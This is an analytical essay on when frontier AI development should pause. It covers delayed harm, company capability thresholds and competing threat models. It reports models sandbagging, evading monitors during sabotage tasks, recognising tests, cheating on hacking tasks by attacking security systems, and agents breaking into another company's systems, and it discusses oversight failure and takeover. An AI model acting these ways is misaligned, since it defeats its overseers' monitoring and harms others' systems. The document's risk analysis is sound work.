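Suppose the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere between 150 and 190. A step from 150 to 160 has a 25% chance of crossing it. If that step proves safe, the expected danger point rises from 170 to 175. But the next 10-point step has a 33% chance of crossing it, and if that is safe too, the one after has a 50% chance, because the range where the danger point could be keeps shrinking. A run of safe steps makes the next one safer only under other assumptions, such as that there may be no danger point at all.

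In this example, going from 150 to 170 carries a 50% risk whether the developer does it in one step or in twenty. Smaller steps don't reduce this risk if the only possible signal of danger is the catastrophe itself.

Small steps help when safety work can raise the danger point between them, or when models show warning signs before they become catastrophic. Suppose alarming but survivable incidents begin 5 points below the danger point. A developer that moves 2 points at a time is certain to land in that warning zone, while one that moves 8 points at a time has a 3 in 8 chance of jumping over it. Small steps are therefore useful mostly because they help developers notice warnings, and the case for them fails if there are no warnings or developers ignore them.

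### When harm is delayed or hidden

Concluding that a step was safe because no harm followed also assumes that harm would show up quickly. Liski and Salanié drop that assumption in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. In their model, reaching an untried level may trigger a catastrophe that arrives only after a random delay. Past steps may therefore have already triggered one that has yet to arrive, so a period without harm is weaker evidence of safety.

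A simple version shows how much weaker. Let *q* be the chance that the last step set a catastrophe in motion, and let τ be the average delay before it becomes visible, with the same chance of appearing each day. After a quiet time *t*, the chance that one is under way is

*q e*^(−*t*/τ) / (1 − *q* + *q e*^(−*t*/τ)).

The table starts from a 25% chance and gives what remains after different waits.

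| Quiet period | If harm takes 30 days on average | If harm takes two years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| 60 days | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| 90 days | 1.6% | 22.8% |
| 1 year | almost zero | 16.8% |

With AI, long delays are plausible. Thieves may keep stolen weights for months before using them. A biological attack needs laboratory work after the model has given advice. Users may take a year to find the method that unlocks a latent ability. A misaligned model might behave well until it has an opportunity to misbehave, in which case the delay depends partly on the model. And if nobody would notice the harm, for example because a model has hidden a flaw in its developer's code, even a long period without visible harm is no evidence of safety.

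An early version of the paper, by Liski and Salanié (2019), finds that the best policy can alternate between rapid steps and cautious periods of waiting, and that a history of rapid increase calls for more caution and less experimentation in total. For example, a company that released six increasingly capable AI models in the past year has reason to be more cautious, because the delayed effects of all six could still be coming. In the published version, experimentation can stop and later resume, so the theory offers some support for a hold that people expect to lift.

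### Limits that wait for better monitoring

Under Pachocki's common limits, developers would approach the danger point in steps and would have to reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI before taking each one. On Kaplan's reading, laboratories could adopt such limits individually.

A milestone suits the problem better than a fixed waiting time because better monitoring can reveal hidden harm sooner. In the table, cutting the average delay before harm becomes visible from two years to 30 days reduces the risk left after 90 quiet days from 22.8% to 1.6%. Without better monitoring, it would take about six quiet years to reach 1.6%.

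The limits would have to be close together. If each limit were set at a loss 0.02 below the last, OpenAI would reach a new one about every seven weeks at its 2026 rate. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so some limits would fall in the middle of a run. The developer could pause there and test the unfinished model. Since it can monitor loss during training, it would have little excuse for overshooting a limit.

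Even a small drop in loss can come with a larger gain in ability than intended. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss, nearly three times the Mythos Preview jump. A careful tester would therefore have to give the paused model substantial post-training before judging it, and the rule would need a second limit on the finished model's scores. Someone also has to decide whether the developer has reached the milestone, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who. A company whose competitors are paused at the same point would have a strong motive to judge its own monitoring good enough.

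### Limits on speed

Amodei's proposal of November 2026 restricts the use of new models instead of setting a level they may not pass. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend this period substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

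This mainly affects *g*, by reducing how much each model helps build the next. If a new model arrives every two months, a 14-day wait removes the newest model's help for about a quarter of that time. A 60-day wait removes nearly all of it, so researchers almost always work with the previous generation. Neither wait stops researchers from using older models or their own ideas, and neither limits how far the next model may exceed the last. A company could obey the rule and still make a jump like Mythos Preview, especially if the jump came from training a larger model.

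Häggström finds the 14 days almost absurdly short. If six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if no progress happened during them. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, but Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. Amodei defends the shorter wait on the grounds that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

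Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such work can raise the danger point, which is one way a pause between steps is supposed to help. But a slower schedule doesn't guarantee smaller steps. If a company trains models half as often and each advance is twice as large, *g* stays the same but *gT* doubles. To limit overshoot, a rule has to limit the size of each advance as well as the average speed.

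### What small steps can't fix

Steps can be too small to measure. An ordinary two-month step on Anthropic's old trend is 2.3 points, while the uncertainty range for a single model on Epoch AI's public index can be nearly seven points wide. A developer may not be able to tell whether its latest model is one step ahead of the last or three. Repeating the measurements reduces random error, but it doesn't reveal an ability that every test misses.

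One developer's caution cannot limit the steps that others take. A laboratory that is catching up can make a large jump in capability by copying methods that the leaders needed years to find. The jump may not surprise the leaders, but the laboratory's own monitoring may be ready only for its previous model.

The hardest problem with small steps is knowing where to stop. Each new model looks much like the one before, which caused no visible harm, so there is never an obvious reason to refuse the next step. Ten steps that each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe together carry a chance of about 18%. A developer that judges every step separately could accept all ten without deciding that 18% was acceptable.

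## Different risks become dangerous at different capability levels

A developer that raises capability in small steps still has to decide which danger to watch for. Helping someone make a biological weapon takes knowledge of pathogens and the ability to coach a person through laboratory work. Breaking into a power company's computers takes skill with software. A model can improve at one without improving at the other, so it can pass the danger point for one risk while still being below it for the others.

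The leading companies' policies deal mainly with four dangers. The table paraphrases the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed to design a new one | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm. A lower level covers significant harm |
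| Cyberattack | No written threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale. Critical: attacks many hardened systems through unknown flaws without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers at up to five times their cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant. Critical: full automation | AI progress speeds up substantially. A higher level: replaces any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
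| Escape from human oversight | Has enough access, autonomy and stealth that sabotage leading towards catastrophe is plausible | Research categories only | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |

Google DeepMind also has an exploratory capability level for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings.

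Companies that name the same danger can still set different thresholds for it. Anthropic would count its researchers as replaceable by AI even if the AI cost five times as much as they do, while Google DeepMind requires the costs to be roughly equal. If the price of running a model halved every year, Anthropic's threshold would be met about two years earlier. Anthropic also revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 to fit the threat better, but the revision did not change the danger itself.

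### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds differ mainly in who the attacker is. The lower one concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The model would have to teach them the procedures, identify their mistakes and stay useful over a long project. The higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and well-trained recent PhDs that wants to make a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. This team can already do laboratory work, but it lacks one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could lead the design. The model would have to replace that specialist.

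Leading models are reportedly between the two thresholds. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), a published report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

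OpenAI's latest model shows that abilities can grow unevenly. OpenAI calls it one of its two most capable released models in cybersecurity, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, finds that its scores on the tests for High biological ability fell slightly and that it made only a little progress on those for Critical. He doubts that it deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't sure, partly because the model may recognise tests and hold back.

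### A trial with real laboratory work

Written tests may be a poor guide to the lower weapons threshold, which depends on hands-on skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had received help, and independent judges assessed the results, so this is much better evidence than most in the field.

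By then, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues point out that such tests leave out hands-on skill, much of which is hard to put into words. The tests also don't show how a novice uses a model. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it usefully and follow the answer correctly, many times over, while a test question starts from a problem that an expert has already identified.

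An invented example shows how a large gain in knowledge can disappear in the laboratory. Suppose a project has five stages, and a novice needs both the right plan and steady hands at each. Without a model, the novice gets the plan right 60% of the time, and with one, 95%. Either way, the handwork succeeds half the time. The chance of finishing is

without the model: (0.60 × 0.5)⁵ = 0.2%; with it: (0.95 × 0.5)⁵ = 2.4%.

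The model has made success ten times as likely. But with about 76 people in each group of the trial, there would probably be no successes in one group and one or two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a real effect. If 10% of unaided novices would finish a task, a trial of 153 people split evenly would detect a doubling to 20% only about two times in five, though it would usually detect an increase to 30%. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects. It also didn't test the expert teams that Anthropic's higher threshold covers.

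The trial also can't show how later models would perform. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 index points a year, the best models of December 2026 are about 20 points ahead of those in the trial. A newer model could be better at drawing out what a confused beginner needs to know, or its help could be limited by the same difficulties with manual work. Only another trial would show which, and the results of this one, on models from the previous summer, weren't available until February 2026. A developer who waited for such results before choosing a hold point would be acting on evidence about eight months old.

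In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat a new model as High in biology. Compared with the trial's results, that rating looks early, which is good, because the threshold is supposed to come before the danger.

### Cyberattack

To attack a well-defended computer system, a model has to find a flaw the defenders don't know about, turn it into a working attack, and often chain several attacks together. Tests of these skills are more realistic than tests in biology, because the target is software in both the test and the real attack.

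Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, though the company's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Written thresholds therefore don't cover every case in which a company will act.

OpenAI does have written levels, and its Astra model moved through them quickly. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached it. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.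 In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

External testing gave a similar result. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which specialists had reviewed for security and which had no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before a technical fault stopped the last, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of them.

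The rule for runs of failures also works for runs of successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on this network, where GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, so we can say with 95% confidence that its success rate there is at least 0.05^(1/12), or 78%. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so the figure applies better to a stolen or unprotected model than to the public version.

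### Automated AI research

AI research is on the list, although it harms nobody directly, because it could make all the other danger points arrive sooner. Anthropic gives this as one reason for testing AI research before other sciences. To do this research, a model needs to write and debug code, run experiments, and judge which results are worth following up, over projects that last weeks or months.

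Anthropic's threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles. If better methods and more computing normally multiply a developer's effective computing by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 9 twice in a year, or by 81. Anthropic compares the new rate with the fastest one it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating in AI self-improvement.

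The elicitation gap should be smaller for AI research than for weapons. Google DeepMind points out that criminals may work harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability, but nobody is likely to put much more effort into AI research than a leading AI company. Such a company can therefore learn a lot about its models' research ability from how fast its own work is going.

But a threshold based on observed progress comes late. Google DeepMind's level for research acceleration applies to a model that *has been used* to speed up AI development substantially, so a developer that waits to observe this will hold only after the acceleration has begun. Anthropic's wording covers a doubling that the company observes *or expects*, so the company can stop earlier, but to do so it must rely on a forecast.

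### Escape from human oversight

To escape oversight, a model would need to know when people are watching, hide its intentions from them, and have access to something worth taking or sabotaging. The first two are abilities, but access depends on how the model is used. Anthropic describes its thresholds as "capability or usage", and the one for this risk depends heavily on usage, since it applies to systems that people rely on and give extensive access. An unchanged model could cross it if a company put it in charge of training its successor.

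Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI began studying whether models can conceal abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent shutdown. The company put these risks into "research" categories instead of giving them High and Critical levels.

Current models already partly have the relevant abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when told to, can deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors in some tests and shows more signs of knowing that it is being tested.

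Willingness to cheat, by contrast, seems to have fallen. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good news, but a cautious developer would still base its hold point on ability. A model that can recognise tests may behave well because it recognises them, and OpenAI lists awareness of testing as a limitation of its alignment results.

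### When models reached the written lines

The next table puts the main announcements in order. It also draws on OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, *GPT-5 System Card*, *GPT-5.6 System Card* and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

| Date | Model | Danger | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical | OpenAI treats it as High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | Biological and chemical | OpenAI treats it as High |
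| February 2026 | An OpenAI model | Cyber | The first that OpenAI treats as High |
| 10 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | Not crossed, according to Anthropic |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | No written threshold; Anthropic limits access to selected partners |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Several | High in biology and cyber, below High in AI self-improvement, according to OpenAI |
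| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Cyber | OpenAI can't rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, before release | Cyber | OpenAI concludes that it is Critical and releases it two days later |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Biological and chemical | Anthropic treats it as reaching the lower threshold |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Biological and chemical | Anthropic judges that it is below the higher threshold |
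| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Several | Critical in cyber, High in biology and AI self-improvement |

OpenAI released a model with a High rating in biology 16 months before it released one with a High rating in AI self-improvement. At 14 index points a year, that gap is about 19 points, far more than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Two people who agree about every measurement could therefore choose hold points more than a year apart because they worry about different risks.

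The dates are less precise than they look, because "treats as High" often means that the company couldn't rule out the ability and took precautions. Crossing a threshold requires a company to add safeguards but not to stop, so OpenAI could release Astra two days after giving it the highest rating in its framework. No publicly known catastrophe has followed in the three months since, but this is weak evidence that Astra with its safeguards is below the danger point, because harm can be delayed.

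### Why the danger point depends on more than the model

A model's ability is only one of the things that decide whether it causes harm. Take attacks by criminals as an example. The number that succeed in a year is roughly

successful attacks = *A* × *b* × *q* × *d*,

where *A* is the number of attempts, *b* is the share that get past the safeguards, *q* is the chance that the model is good enough to do its part, and *d* is the chance that the defenders fail to stop the attack. Suppose society can tolerate at most *H* successful attacks a year. The danger point is then the capability level at which *q* reaches *H* / (*A* × *b* × *d*). If the safeguards let through half as many attempts, the model can be twice as likely to succeed before the same amount of harm follows.

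Under the invented slope from the discussion of jumps, each index point multiplies the odds of success by about 1.65. While success is rare, multiplying *A*, *b* or *d* by a factor *k* therefore lowers the danger point by ln(*k*)/0.5 index points.

| Change | Effect on the danger point |
|---|---|
| Safeguards let through 8.5% of harmful requests instead of 41% | 3.1 points higher |
| Defenders close half of the openings | 1.4 points higher |
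| The developer cuts access from a million users to a thousand | 13.8 points higher |
| The number of attempts grows tenfold | 4.6 points lower |
| Thieves run the model without safeguards, so that 100% gets through instead of 8.5% | 4.9 points lower |

On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and Astra refused 91.5%. That is a large improvement, but on this trend it offsets less than three months of progress. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI adds other layers, such as account bans and software that scans conversations. These layers matter because a determined person will try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

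Restricting access helps much more in this example, as long as none of the criminals are among the thousand users the developer chooses. This is the argument for Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI likewise gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers.

How far defenders can raise the danger point depends on the risk. Google DeepMind expects automated defences and social adaptation to blunt cyberattacks, but warns that defences against some biological and similar threats are hard to build. A company can install a software update in days, whereas a new vaccine takes much longer. A year's hold might therefore let defenders raise the danger point considerably for hacking but hardly at all for biological weapons.

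The number of copies of a model matters most for AI research and oversight. One copy with the skill of a good engineer makes little difference to a large laboratory, but 100,000 copies would outnumber the staff of any laboratory. More copies can also attempt more harmful actions, so monitors miss more of them. A monitor that catches 99.9% of harmful actions misses about one if there are a thousand attempts, and about a thousand if there are a million.

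A model inside a laboratory and a model sold to the public therefore have different danger points. Criminals can't use the internal model unless they steal it or recruit an employee, so the danger points for weapons and hacking by outsiders are higher. But the model may have access to the company's code, its chips and the training of its successors, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. That lowers the danger points for automated research and escape. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 were running an internal test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

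Company policies reflect this difference only in part. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to outsiders. For automated research and misalignment, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use, but not for further development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that High ability in biology requires misuse safeguards only for external release, while High ability in hacking probably also requires protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. A company that stops releasing models but keeps training them has dealt with the dangers from customers but not those from its own use. It may add to the dangers from its own use if it gives its AI researchers the chips it would have used for customers.

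Google DeepMind also considers what other companies have released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for a single company but a bad basis for an industry-wide hold, because each company could cite the others' models as a reason to continue, and none would stop. Anthropic requires its board and an oversight trust to approve a risk report when such an argument plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

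### The first of several crossings

Having several danger points brings the expected date of the first crossing forward, even if no single danger is any closer. Suppose there are three independent dangers. For each, the best estimate is that models will reach the danger point after 24 months of progress at today's rate, with a standard deviation of 12 months and a normal distribution. On average, the smallest of three such quantities lies 0.846 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected first crossing is at

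24 − (0.846 × 12) ≈ 14 months.

A developer who studied each danger separately would get 24 months every time and could easily conclude that it had two years. In fact it should expect to cross one of the danger points 10 months sooner. The chance of crossing any particular one within a year is 16%, but the chance of crossing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.16)³ ≈ 40%.

A fourth danger of the same kind would bring the expected time to the first crossing below 12 months. The companies' lists omit dangers nobody has thought of, so dates calculated from them will tend to be too late.

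Independence is too pessimistic an assumption, though. The same general improvements help a model with biology, hacking and research, so if one danger point arrives later than expected, the others probably will too. Let ρ be the correlation between any two arrival times, from 0 for unrelated dangers to 1 for dangers that always arrive together. The expected first crossing becomes

24 − (0.846 × 12 × √(1 − ρ)).

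| Correlation | Expected first crossing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 17 months |
| 0.9 | 21 months |
| 1 | 24 months |

The effect shrinks slowly as the correlation rises. Even at 0.5, the first crossing comes seven months before the date for any single danger. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but GPT-6.2 Astra's flat results in biology suggest it is below 1, at least over the few months between models.

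A high correlation has a disadvantage too, because the dangers then arrive close together and the developer has less time to deal with one before the next. Automated AI research could also shorten the gaps between dangers. Suppose it arrives first, at 14 months, and doubles the rate of progress. A danger point that was 10 months away is then five months away, so the developer reaches it after 19 months instead of 24. Of the four dangers, the case for a separate hold point is therefore strongest for automated research, even for people who mainly worry about pathogens.

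## Disagreement over how the harm would come about

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured test network in all 12 attempts. People who accept that result can still disagree about what it means for a hold because they have different *threat models*. A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and which AI abilities those steps need. Someone worried about criminals will ask how quickly hospitals and power companies can repair their software. Someone worried about an AI takeover will ask whether the developer would notice if the model broke into a network for its own reasons. Someone worried about runaway research will ask whether the model can also build its successor. These people can place the danger point years apart even if they agree on every measurement.

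### Stopping now or earlier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would set the hold point lowest. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

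The cap is low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and a cap set too high could be disastrous. Scher and colleagues think a treaty would be harder to enforce if governments waited and paused later. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control its use as well as training, which is more invasive than controlling training alone. Delay also lets chips spread to places that inspectors don't know about. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at levels where humanity couldn't recover from a failure, so developers can't count on learning from a smaller accident first.

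A compute cap would not hold capability down for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's 10²⁶ runs in about four years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, that would take about two and a half years. The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, although its drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea". The halt could last decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked.

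The draft treaty treats current applications of AI as safe, so the case for it depends on what the next models might do. That assumption was easier to defend in November 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues say that if a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control its use as well as its training. A year later, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This suggests that the treaty may already be too lenient by the institute's own reasoning.

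The AI Futures Project would also stop at about the present level, but for a different reason. Larsen and colleagues think slowing down is already justified wherever the danger point lies, partly because society isn't ready for self-improving AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting companies to using 15% of their computing to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent a takeover, so they would use it to set up a more durable measure, such as the institute's treaty.

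This is a good argument for slowing down without knowing where the danger lies. It helps less with deciding when to resume, because a government that wants to lift a hold needs some idea of how much more capability it can allow.

### Stopping before AI research runs without people

Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki work for companies that are still building more capable models, and the danger they stress most lies further ahead. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment. One reason is that today's models are occasionally misaligned. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if such models build their successors, misalignment could become more frequent and less understood until people lose control. On this threat model, the hold point belongs just below the level at which models can do research without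 people, and a general capability score is a poor guide to where that level is.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that this level is close but models haven't reached it. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. In a test of speeding up a small training program, the best Claude model made it roughly 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

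Research judgement is further behind. Anthropic picked 129 moments because a researcher had chosen a poor next step, then asked its models to suggest a better one. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI's figures are similarly mixed. The Next Web reports that by mid-August its research agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its staff did. But more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little of the high-level planning.

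Amodei also fears a harm that could come sooner and doesn't require automated research. In September 2026 he wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the OpenAI agents, but more capable, might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, models could reach one danger point between March and September 2027.

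How close a developer can safely come to automated research depends partly on what kind of problem alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment mostly requires careful work, a careful company can go fairly close. If it requires discoveries nobody has made, the institute's much lower hold point is easier to justify.

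Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring, more than capability, to set the pace of AI progress. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, but he says this is becoming less dependable for several reasons. The reasoning now blends with communication that the company has to supervise, and that supervision may teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more thinking without writing it down. His threat model therefore includes the failure of oversight as well as research.

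### Stopping while oversight still works

Carlsmith makes oversight central in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI models are capable enough to radically improve safety work but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The sweet spot runs from a capability level *U*, at which models become that useful, to a level *D*, at which they could defeat the precautions. Better security and monitoring widen it by raising *D*. He calls the range above *D* the "spicy zone", where models could take over and people have to rely on them not wanting to.

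This implies a hold point somewhere between *U* and *D*, where a limited pause allows the most safety work. Suppose governments and companies will accept a 12-month pause, and models in the useful range triple the speed of safety research. Pausing in that range would then produce three years' worth of research, compared with one year's worth below it.

Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. An early pause could make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have had practice. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of developers who race towards the point of danger and promise to stop just before it.

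The useful range might not exist, if *D* comes before *U*, or it might be too narrow. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 index points a year, developers would pass through a 7-point range in six months, or in three months if automated research doubled the rate. Models might speed up capability research before they could do much for safety, or they might sabotage the safety work. Scher and colleagues doubt that the approach would work, arguing that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build and use.

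Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Still, the experiment suggests that models are already very useful for well-defined safety research.

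At the other end, GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to sabotage a task. Evading monitors is far from enough to disempower humanity, but it is one of the abilities a takeover would need. Together these results suggest that leading models may have entered the useful range, but the results don't show how much of it is left.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay asks whose precautions count, since the most capable AI a company could handle if it did everything right may be far more capable than the one it can handle in practice. On this view, AI becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability in a careless laboratory than in a careful one.

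### When no level of the model marks the danger

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI should be treated as a "normal technology". In their post *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They apply this idea to misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that the amount of harm AI does depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and on how well society can withstand attacks and recover.

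Their best example is computer security. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding software flaws, and anyone can download them. They came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker who gets advice from a model still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can intervene at those later steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology.

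Kapoor and Narayanan consider restrictions on AI brittle. Controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo a policy that relies on restrictions, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its defences.

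This view gives no reason to hold the model at a particular point. At most, it supports short delays before release, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that these could give defenders time to prepare. They expect some pain in the transition and say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

The 2026 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits their account of biology, since help from AI made no significant difference to novices' practical work. The evidence on hacking is less clear. In its first weeks of restricted use, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, which is the kind of help defenders need. But Anthropic said defenders couldn't repair the flaws fast enough. Defenders also got this head start because Anthropic had limited who could use the model.

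The larger gap in the argument is that it covers misuse in much more depth than a model that works against its own developer. In that case, the attacker is already inside, and the defenders may depend on the same model to check their work. Scher and colleagues add that some technologies may always favour attackers. Even where defence would eventually win, attackers could strike before the defenders were ready.

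Both camps think restraint by a few companies or one country would gain only months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that a halt must cover every country and its chips, while Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should use those months to build defences.

### Where the views part

People disagree about whether a less capable system could cause a catastrophe partly because they define "catastrophe" differently. Amodei would count a botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Scher and colleagues are most concerned about permanent disempowerment or extinction, and they think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented attacks that use AI as a tool. Two people could therefore agree that such a botnet is possible in 2027 but disagree about whether models will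 have reached the danger point by then.

They also disagree about whether warning signs would come first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to react nimbly to impacts that nobody can foresee. This works only if the early harms are visible and survivable. The attack by OpenAI's agents was both, and it helped persuade Amodei to call for slower development. But it doesn't show that people would also notice a more capable swarm before it did serious damage. Scher and colleagues expect the worst failures to come without earlier, smaller failures that people could learn from.

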